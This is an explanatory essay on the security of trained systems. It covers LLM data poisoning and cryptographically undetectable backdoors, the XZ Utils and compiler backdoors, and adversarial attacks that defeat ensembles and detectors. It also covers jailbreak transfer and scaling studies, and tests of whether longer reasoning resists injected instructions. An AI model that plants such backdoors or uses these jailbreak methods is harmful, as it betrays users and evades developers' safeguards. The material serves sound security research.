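About 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack every model tested by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained the models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of training text. Researchers used to assume that the attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models safer. If the share were 0.1%, the attacker would need 6 million poisoned tokens for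 the smallest training set and 260 million for the largest. The 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The constant number makes sense if the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, because extra ordinary text then contains nothing that contradicts them. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller dataset used to adapt a finished model.

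The main experiment tested a mild backdoor, which made the model write gibberish after the trigger. An attacker would also have to get documents past the developer's filters, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. Still, anyone can publish 250 web pages, and developers collect much of their training text from the web.

### A backdoor that tests cannot find

A dishonest supplier who trains the model himself can do better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that he can hide a backdoor from any practical test, and their first method works for every kind of classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Let h be an honest classifier with the answers 0 and 1. The supplier delivers

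h′(x) = 1 − h(x) if x contains a valid signature, and h′(x) = h(x) otherwise

The signature is encoded in details of the input too small to notice, such as the last digits of its numbers. The supplier can slightly change any input to add a signature, which makes h′ give the opposite answer. A customer can test h′ for years without finding such an input, because that would require forging a signature.

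The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does, and that the customer only sends inputs and reads outputs. Someone who takes the system apart might find the step that checks signatures. A second method removes that weakness, but only for certain learning algorithms, in which the trainer first draws a large set of random numbers and then fits weights on top of them. The dishonest trainer draws numbers with a secret pattern. Even a customer who has the weights and all the training data could not tell these numbers from ordinary random ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Nobody has proved the same for the large networks that companies deploy.

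The first method doesn't depend on training. A programmer could put the same signature check into a hand-written program, and testers who only ran the program wouldn't find it either.

### Flaws that the source code does not contain

Although people can read a program's source code, doing so may not reveal a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers turn source code into machine code with a compiler, which is itself a program. Thompson described a compiler altered in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both alterations to the copy. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, and recompiling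 both with the altered compiler will reinsert the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler later devised a test for this trick. The owner compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If neither compiler has been tampered with and the process always gives the same output, the final copy matches the original compiler bit for bit. The test works because the source code determines what the machine code should be. A model's weights have no source that a person could read and approve. The nearest equivalent is to repeat the training run, which would reproduce anything planted in the data.

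In 2024, attackers nearly succeeded with a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools found on most Linux computers. One tired volunteer had maintained the tools for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan started sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably false, complained that the maintainer was too slow, and Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing the backdoor, with its harmful machine code disguised as damaged files for testing the decompressor. The instructions for unpacking that code were in the package that Linux distributors download, but not in the public source code record, where reviewers would have looked.

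On some Linux systems, sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, indirectly loads the xz library. The backdoor took over a function that sshd uses and checked login attempts for a command with a valid signature. Whoever held the secret key could run any command on the machine, while the server looked normal to everyone else. This was in effect the first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, implemented in ordinary software.

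The proof covers a system's answers but not how long it takes to produce them, and a delay led to the discovery of the xz backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in speed on a test version of Debian Linux when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and that a login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd memory warnings from an earlier test. He traced the delay to the xz library, found the hidden code, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

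## Does diversity protect either kind of system?

An attack that works on one system may fail on another that does the same job in a different way. Some engineers therefore build several versions of a system and hope that no single attack will work on all of them. This helps less when the versions often fail on the same inputs.

Suppose that three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, that the only possible answers are yes and no, and that the system gives the answer at least two versions agree on. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

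3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The first term covers inputs on which exactly two versions fail, and the second covers inputs on which all three do. If the versions are identical, they always fail together, and the majority is wrong on 1% of inputs, just like a single version.

These figures describe inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who has copies of the three versions can test inputs in private until two versions fail together, then use that input as often as he likes. If the failures are independent, he needs about 3,400 random tries on average, which takes a computer little time. If the versions share a weakness, he needs fewer tries, and once he understands the weakness he can construct inputs that exploit it. Even a shared failure on one input in a million, which hardly matters to ordinary users, may be enough for an attack.

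### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system chooses its output by a vote among the versions' outputs. Engineers usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

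The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shared teachers don't explain this, because one program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

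About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases, although the specification was clear on this point. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs and another on 231, including the same 37. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

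Voting would still have greatly reduced failures on random inputs. The failure counts imply that, for three programs picked at random, at least two would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, while a single program failed on 702 on average. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 1 input in a million. An attacker with copies of the three programs would need about 27,000 random tries to find a shared failure, compared with about 900,000 if failures were independent.

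The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

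Some safety systems compare the outputs of two programs and stop if they differ. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two separately written programs gave different results. To cause a collision, an attacker would need an input that makes both programs give the same wrong result, but could stop the trains by causing an error in just one.

### One operating system on nearly every desk

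Different versions of a program can also protect a population of computers without voting, because an attack that spreads from machine to machine stops when it reaches a different kind. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the world had given up this protection by using Microsoft Windows nearly everywhere. Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had recently spread through huge numbers of Windows machines, helped by how similar those machines were. The report argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that also works on the spares. It recommended using more than one operating system.

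Dan Geer, the report's lead author, lost his job over it at a consulting company that had Microsoft as a client. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. An airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault in one of them, because each type needs its own parts and training.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later expressed doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm had reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Two computers with the same operating system often have different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates, so they are less alike than cloned potatoes. He added that two operating systems are little better than one, that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that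 an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

An organisation that pays for variety may get less than it thinks. Two servers with different operating systems may contain the same library, and an attack on that library works on both. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory. Geer then wrote, in a post quoted by Slashdot, that the danger had moved from Windows to widely reused components.

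### Shuffling the memory

Computers can produce some diversity automatically, with almost no extra effort. Geer, in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use "monoculture" in this sense, in 1997. She also proposed making each copy of a program slightly different, so that an attack prepared on one copy would fail on others. Address-space randomisation does this by loading a program's parts at random places in memory. In March 2006, Microsoft announced "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista as a defence against viruses and worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

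Windows Vista could load a program at any of 256 locations in memory. An exploit written for one location would work on about one computer in 256 and usually crash the program on the rest, which would slow a worm considerably.

An attacker with enough tries can defeat randomisation by guessing. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a Linux system with 65,536 possible positions. The server handled visitors in copies of one process, all with the same memory layout. A wrong guess crashed one copy, and they could try the next position on another. They got in after 216 seconds on average. Modern 64-bit systems have far more positions, so blind guessing is usually impractical.

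Attackers now more often use a second flaw that makes the program reveal an address. The system moves each large block of code as a whole, so the distances inside it stay the same and an attacker can work out the location of everything in the block from one address. Like the secret hash functions that protect hash tables, randomisation works only while the attacker doesn't know the secret. It also doesn't stop attacks that don't use addresses, such as SQL injection.

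### Networks that learn the same weaknesses

Copies of a trained model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy misleads them all. Developers often reuse a published model to avoid the cost of training their own. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, cite a study of Android apps that use Google's TensorFlow Lite, a program for running neural networks on phones. Over 87% of the apps were structurally similar to one another, and an attack succeeded on all ten representative apps tested.

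Networks that different people train separately also share some of their weaknesses. As described earlier, a standard attack on one picture classifier also misled a newly trained one about half the time, probably because both had learned many of the same fragile patterns.

Keeping a model secret is less useful when attacks transfer between models. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes how an attacker can send chosen inputs to the hidden model, train a substitute on its answers, and attack the substitute with full knowledge of its internals. Inputs that work on the substitute are likely to work on the hidden model too.

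Defences can share weaknesses in the same way. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined three detectors that other researchers had designed to recognise altered pictures. They built adversarial examples that got past one detector and tried them on the other two:

| Attack built against | Gets past Gong's detector | Gets past Metzen's detector | Gets past Feinman's detector |
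|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Adding Feinman's detector to either of the others helped little, since almost every attack that got past them also got past it. Combining Gong's and Metzen's helped more, because about half of the attacks on one failed on the other. But an attacker who knows about all three detectors can target them together. When Warren He and colleagues did this, the change they needed was only 60% larger than for a network with no detector, and still too small to see.

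### Votes among networks

A group of networks that decide together, called an ensemble, usually averages its members' outputs:

F(x) = (1/K) · (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_K(x))

Averaging the outputs of several networks often improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the networks' accidental errors partly cancel. But an attacker who knows all the networks can treat their average as one larger network. Its gradient is the average of their gradients, and the attacker can follow it in the usual way.

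He and colleagues also tested an ensemble designed to be diverse. For handwritten digits, it had one classifier that recognised all ten digits and 20 specialists that each handled only some of them. For every picture they tried, they found an attack that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree on the wrong digit it aimed for. The ensemble's inventors had expected this to be impossible. The average change to the picture was 81% larger than for a single network, so the diversity made the attack harder, but the altered digits still looked normal to people.

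Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members of an ensemble to give the right answer the highest probability but spread the remaining probability over different wrong answers. Given a picture of a dog, one network might give most of the remaining probability to "car" and "frog", and another to "plane" and "cat". An attack that pushes the first network towards "frog" then shouldn't push the second in the same direction.

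The method did not reduce accuracy on unaltered small colour photographs. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range, an ordinary ensemble of three networks was 23.4% accurate and the diverse ensemble was 48.4% accurate. With changes of up to 2%, accuracy was 6.6% for the ordinary ensemble and 30.4% for the diverse one. Attacks built on one member of the diverse ensemble also misled the other members less often.

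The attack used in these tests was too weak. It took only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, so a pixel that moved the wrong way even once might never reach the limit. In 2020, researchers defeated this ensemble with a stronger attack, and they also defeated the twelve other defences mentioned earlier. Training for diversity probably makes an attack on one member less likely to transfer to the others, but an attacker who can see all the members doesn't depend on transfer.

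*ATHENA* (2020) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Its experiments suggest that two or three such defences are too few to cover every kind of attack, but that the members of a large and varied collection can make up for each other's weaknesses. If the attacker has full knowledge of the system, however, the important question is whether adding classifiers increases the work needed to attack it.

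### Eight models for the price of one

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked many vision-language models, which read pictures as well as text. For each model, they followed the gradient to find a single picture that made it answer harmful requests. The picture always worked on the model they had attacked, usually within 500 steps. They then looked for one picture that would work on eight models at once, and found one for each of the three groups of eight they tried, in about as many steps as a single model took.

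Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 models, changing one factor after another, and none of these pictures worked on a model it had not been made to attack. A picture that jailbroke eight models failed on a ninth, even when the ninth shared its language model or its image-reading part with one of the eight.

Schaeffer and colleagues had expected pictures that jailbreak one model to jailbreak others too, because text attacks had transferred. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used models with public weights to find strings of text that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, whose weights they couldn't see. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meade and others have since questioned how well such strings transfer. They have no firm explanation for the difference between pictures and text, and stress that their failure to find transferable pictures doesn't prove that none exist.

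The pictures did transfer between closely related models. Four of the models started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. A picture built against one raised the others' score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model under attack. When the researchers built a picture against eight close relatives of a target, without using the target itself, it worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack. One exception was a model trained in two stages instead of one, which resisted even this attack. So real differences between models can protect against an attacker who can't see the target, but a new version made by training an old one a little longer may not be different enough.

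### Models that agree on wrong answers

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would give a third, since each question had three wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

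Wrong official answers may explain part of the last finding, because when good models agree on the right answer to such a question, the researchers count it as a shared error. It is also unclear how well shared mistakes on exam questions predict shared weaknesses under attack, since nobody was trying to mislead these models. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a second model will catch what the first one missed. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. Systems that use one language model to check another, as some layered classifiers do, could have the same problem.

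The finding also matters for N-version programming, the oldest form of diversity in hand-written software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again, because language models have made each version cheap to produce. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that the code one language model writes varies less than the code it learned from. Twenty-seven programs from one model may therefore fail on the same inputs more often than the students' programs did, although nobody seems to have repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment to check.

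### Voting together or standing side by side

Papernot suggested in 2018 that combining different learning systems is one way to improve security, whereas mixing conventional systems adds complexity and generally harms security.

Papernot's example of a useful combination concerns privacy rather than adversarial examples. The owner of sensitive records divides them into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each person's record affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote, and an outsider can learn very little about it from the result. Papernot also mentions that models trained on separately collected data would be less exposed to poisoning. If eleven models vote, an attacker who corrupts one model's data controls one vote and needs five more for a majority. This protection comes from separating the data and doesn't require the models to make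 different mistakes. It fails if the separate collections all include the same poisoned web pages.

His claim looks too optimistic for adversarial examples. The ensembles that He and colleagues attacked could be fooled only with somewhat larger changes to the pictures, but the attack still succeeded on every picture.

His example of a harmful mixture is a network of computers with different versions of an operating system. Schneier's point about the weakest part supports him. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to break into each of three systems, independently. The chance that he can break into at least one is

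1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

while the chance that he can break into all three is one in a million. If the three were identical, both chances would be 1%. A mixed network is therefore worse for an owner who would be ruined by a single break-in, such as a theft of passwords, and much better for one who mainly fears losing every computer on the same day.

But Papernot's two examples also differ in how the parts are arranged. His learners vote, so an attacker has to mislead a majority, whereas his computers are separate targets, so an attacker needs to compromise only one. Hand-written programs can vote too, as the radar programs could have done, and trained models can be separate targets. If a company lets its customers choose among three language models, an attacker will choose the one that is easiest to jailbreak.

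## Do design, size or extra computation make trained systems harder to attack?

Some language models take far more work to jailbreak than others, so how engineers build a trained system must affect how hard it is to attack. Engineers can change its architecture, give it more weights, or let it do more computation before it answers. If any of these changes eliminated the weakness, the weakness would be a property of current designs, not of trained systems in general.

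### Convolutions against transformers

Around 2021 several researchers reported that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks, the older design, which analyses a picture starting from small regions. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) called these comparisons unfair. The comparisons had set a convolutional network with about 25 million weights against a transformer with 86 million, and the two were often trained on different data, for different lengths of time and with different ways of varying the pictures.

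Bai and colleagues trained two networks of similar size, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S, each for 100 passes through ImageNet. Each classified about 77% of ordinary photographs correctly. When an attacker could change every pixel by 0.1% of its range, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the convolutional network 17.8%. At 4/255 of the range (about 1.6%), a standard size in such tests, both networks' accuracy fell to zero.

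The transformer also did better after adversarial training, with 35.5% accuracy under attack compared with 26.4%. But this gap came from one small formula. Each network passes its intermediate numbers through an activation function, and ResNet-50 normally uses

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

which has a sharp corner at zero. The transformer uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Adversarial training works less well with the corner. When Bai and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50, its accuracy under attack rose to 35.51%, against 35.50% for the transformer.

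The results were similar for an attack that covers up to a tenth of the picture with textured patches. The transformer kept 47.7% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for the convolutional network. However, the transformer had trained on photographs with pieces of other photographs pasted over them, which helps a model learn to ignore patches. When pasting and some random distortions were added to the convolutional network's training, its accuracy rose to 52.4%.

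This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the transformer still did better on unusual photographs that nobody had tampered with. Against deliberate attacks, however, training mattered more than architecture. This fits the Go experiments, in which a transformer had the same weakness as KataGo in handling rings of stones.

### Copying the visual system

People don't seem to mistake a slightly altered picture of a dog for an ostrich, so some researchers have designed networks that imitate biological vision. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of ResNet-50 with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many cells in this area respond to edges at a particular angle. The model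 included random noise like that of real neurons, and the team trained the rest of the network as usual.

Average accuracy over a set of attacks rose from about 16% to 51%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 72%. That is a large gain for a network with no adversarial training. But the attacks that limited the change to each pixel were weak, because they allowed a change of at most 1/255, a quarter of the limit that reduced the accuracy of both of Bai's undefended networks to zero. Part of the gain also came from the noise, which makes the gradient harder for an attacker to follow.

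*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes an image classifier inspired by eye movements. The eye constantly makes tiny jumps, so the brain receives many slightly shifted views of an object, some of them blurred. The classifier makes four versions of each picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, adds noise and small shifts, and processes all four together.

The classifier also combines predictions from its own intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when a network classifies an altered picture of a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly classify it as a dog. If the network averaged these predictions, one layer with a large error could outweigh the rest. CrossMax, their rule for combining the predictions, puts the layers' scores on a common scale, ranks the scores for each class, and uses one from below the top, such as the third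 highest.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifier was about 72% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. This was comparable to the best defended networks, although the classifier had no adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features in a picture altered to be classified as a cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign that the network had learned something closer to human vision.

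Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found an old problem. The noise and the voting rule spoiled the gradient. They trained the classifier with its inventors' public code, which gives a somewhat lower starting score on CIFAR-10 than the paper reported, and improved the attack one step at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
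|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test that the inventors used | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradient taken from a copy that simply averages the votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. None of the steps needed a new idea. Attacks on robust networks often produce recognisable changes, but this classifier shows that such changes can also appear when a network is not very robust.

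The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of their report, where a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

### Are brains harder to fool?

A brain is a trained system in the sense used here, because its behaviour comes from evolution and experience rather than from rules someone wrote. If brains withstand this kind of attack, learning can produce robustness, even if engineers don't yet know how. This is hard to test because nobody can calculate a brain's gradient. Researchers have to build an attack on artificial networks and see whether it also works on brains, which would be a weak test of any picture classifier.

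In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed, Shreya Shankar and colleagues tested whether pictures altered to mislead ten networks at once would also mislead people. They changed each pixel by up to 32 of its 255 brightness levels. Volunteers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by random patterns that cut short their processing of it, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on the altered pictures. To check whether any change of that size would confuse people, the researchers also added the same changes upside down, which caused fewer mistakes.

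So attacks on networks transfer to people's first impressions. The experiment doesn't show that people would be wrong if they could look properly, and the changes were eight times as large as those that completely defeat an undefended network.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. Volunteers saw two copies of a picture, each altered to push a network towards a different class, and were asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels. But the volunteers could have known that both pictures showed a vase, so the result is evidence of a slight preference between nearly identical pictures rather than a mistake about what they show.

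In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Chong Guo, Michael Lee and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of the macaque brain that is important for recognising objects. They used an artificial network as a stand-in to work out which small changes to a picture would most alter the neurons' activity. The neurons were about as sensitive to these changes as the units of adversarially trained networks.

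This is the most direct of the three experiments, and it counts against the idea that engineers need only copy the brain's neurons. However, it measured the monkeys' neurons and not their judgments, which could still be reliable if the brain combines signals from many sensitive neurons well. The stand-in network was also imperfect, so the neurons may be more sensitive than the attack revealed.

People are probably more robust than ordinary classifiers to tiny changes in pictures. Researchers don't know how much more, because they have never attacked a person with anything close to the access they have to a network.

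### Larger models

More weights can help a great deal when engineers also train a network to resist attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Zeyu Wang, Xianhang Li and colleagues trained a picture classifier with about a billion weights on about 5 billion examples. It kept 71% accuracy under the same kind of attack that left Bai's two networks with 35.5%, but it still misclassified more than a quarter of the pictures.

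Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers that answer simple questions, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. The main attack used the gradient to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text, and it succeeded if the model then misclassified a text it had previously classified correctly.

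Among models that had not been trained to resist attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. When the task was to tell which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

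Larger Qwen models refused harmful questions more reliably under attack, but these versions had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think size helps a model benefit from such training. In their own adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. The larger models were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through, though no model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

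Earlier findings on model size are mixed, according to a survey by Canale (2026) in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. One team found that models trained on human feedback became harder for people to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion weights. Another found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour they want, the attack worked on larger models with fewer examples, presumably because larger models are better at picking up a pattern.

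### Who gains more from extra computation?

Howe and colleagues also asked what happens when both sides spend more. For each Pythia model they measured how much computation D the defender had put into adversarial training, and how much computation A an attacker then needed to succeed on 2% of spam messages. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results lie roughly on straight lines, so

A ≈ c · Dˢ

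and the slope s was below 1 for every model. If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. At any given size, then, attackers gained ground when both sides doubled their spending.

But the lines for larger models were higher, because attacking a larger model takes more computation. Howe and colleagues infer that defenders might have the advantage in the long run, if the trend continues far beyond the sizes they tested. The slopes also don't reflect that the defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to start this attack again for every message.

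Canale reanalysed these data to estimate how much computation it takes to bring attack success below 10%. The amount grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, and the exponent's 95% interval was 0.42 to 0.78. A model 100 times as large would need about 16 times as much computation for defence but about 100 times as much for ordinary training, so defence becomes a smaller share of the total. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single-author preprint about classifiers built from an old family of models and tested against a known attack, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading assistants.

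An attacker can also keep trying after a failure. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) models the chance that k attempts all fail. With little or no adversarial text in the prompt, this chance falls slowly, as a power of k, so the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts to reduce it much. With a strong jailbreak it falls exponentially, so each further attempt removes about the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. Tests on several models showed curves of the same general shape. A defence that only weakens the jailbreak text could therefore make repeated attempts much less effective, even if some still succeed.

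### More reasoning before the answer

Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning uses more computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether it also makes two of the company's early reasoning models harder to attack. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks.

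Many of their tests used arithmetic because the right answer is unambiguous. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers and then asked for a sum or a product. The attacker could write anything between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Longer attacks worked better, but for any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In a few cases it rose at first, because the model also needs some computation to multiply by seven. In most settings, instructions hidden in web pages also failed once the model reasoned for long enough.

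Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty of them tried to get forbidden content out of one model at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced:

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

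The most reasoning doubled the attackers' work, but a doubling from 11 attempts to 23 won't discourage many people.

Extra reasoning stopped helping where the rule itself was unclear. When an automated attacker could reword harmful questions freely, it succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Often it removed the sign of bad intent and asked for general information that a model may be allowed to give. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's policy and the test's scoring, not to a failure of robustness. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't close a loophole in it. The spam filters had the same problem, since nobody has written down exactly what counts as spam.

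Reasoning also gives attackers something new to interfere with. One prompt got the smaller model to cut its reasoning short, which made other attacks work better. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller, openly available models more robust, but only when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may include in its reasoning what it leaves out of its final answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

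Results from 2026 conflict on whether more reasoning makes even the final answers safer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model had to piece together a harmful request from separate parts of the prompt. It responded safely 72% of the time with little reasoning, 91% with a medium amount and 92% with a lot. But *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that jailbreaks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 worked best when the models could reason at length and least well when reasoning was switched off. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-8B had a safety score under attack of 52.0% when it reasoned and 75.6% when it did not.

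The conflict may depend on whether reasoning affects the decision to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal numbers of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Switching reasoning on changed the usual response to at most 30% of requests, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

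These models therefore seem to do much of their reasoning after they have already made a decision. But when a request is hidden in several pieces, the model has to work out what the request is before it can refuse. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they resisted a jailbreak, and that this share fell as the attacks became more complex. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. That would explain why OpenAI's models benefited more than some small open ones, although the studies also differ in their attacks and scoring.

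Even where extra reasoning helps, a defender who can't tell which requests are hostile has to apply it to all of them, while an attacker needs computation only for their own attempts.

### Will the weakness fade?

FAR.AI, the AI safety non-profit behind much of the research on KataGo, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it may well not. To its knowledge, no trained system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood an attacker with ample resources. The same is true of most software, it conceded, but software security had improved over the years until few people could find a serious flaw in a major operating system, whereas breaking a trained system was often "alarmingly easy". (Cheap AI searches have since made the first half of that comparison less comfortable.)

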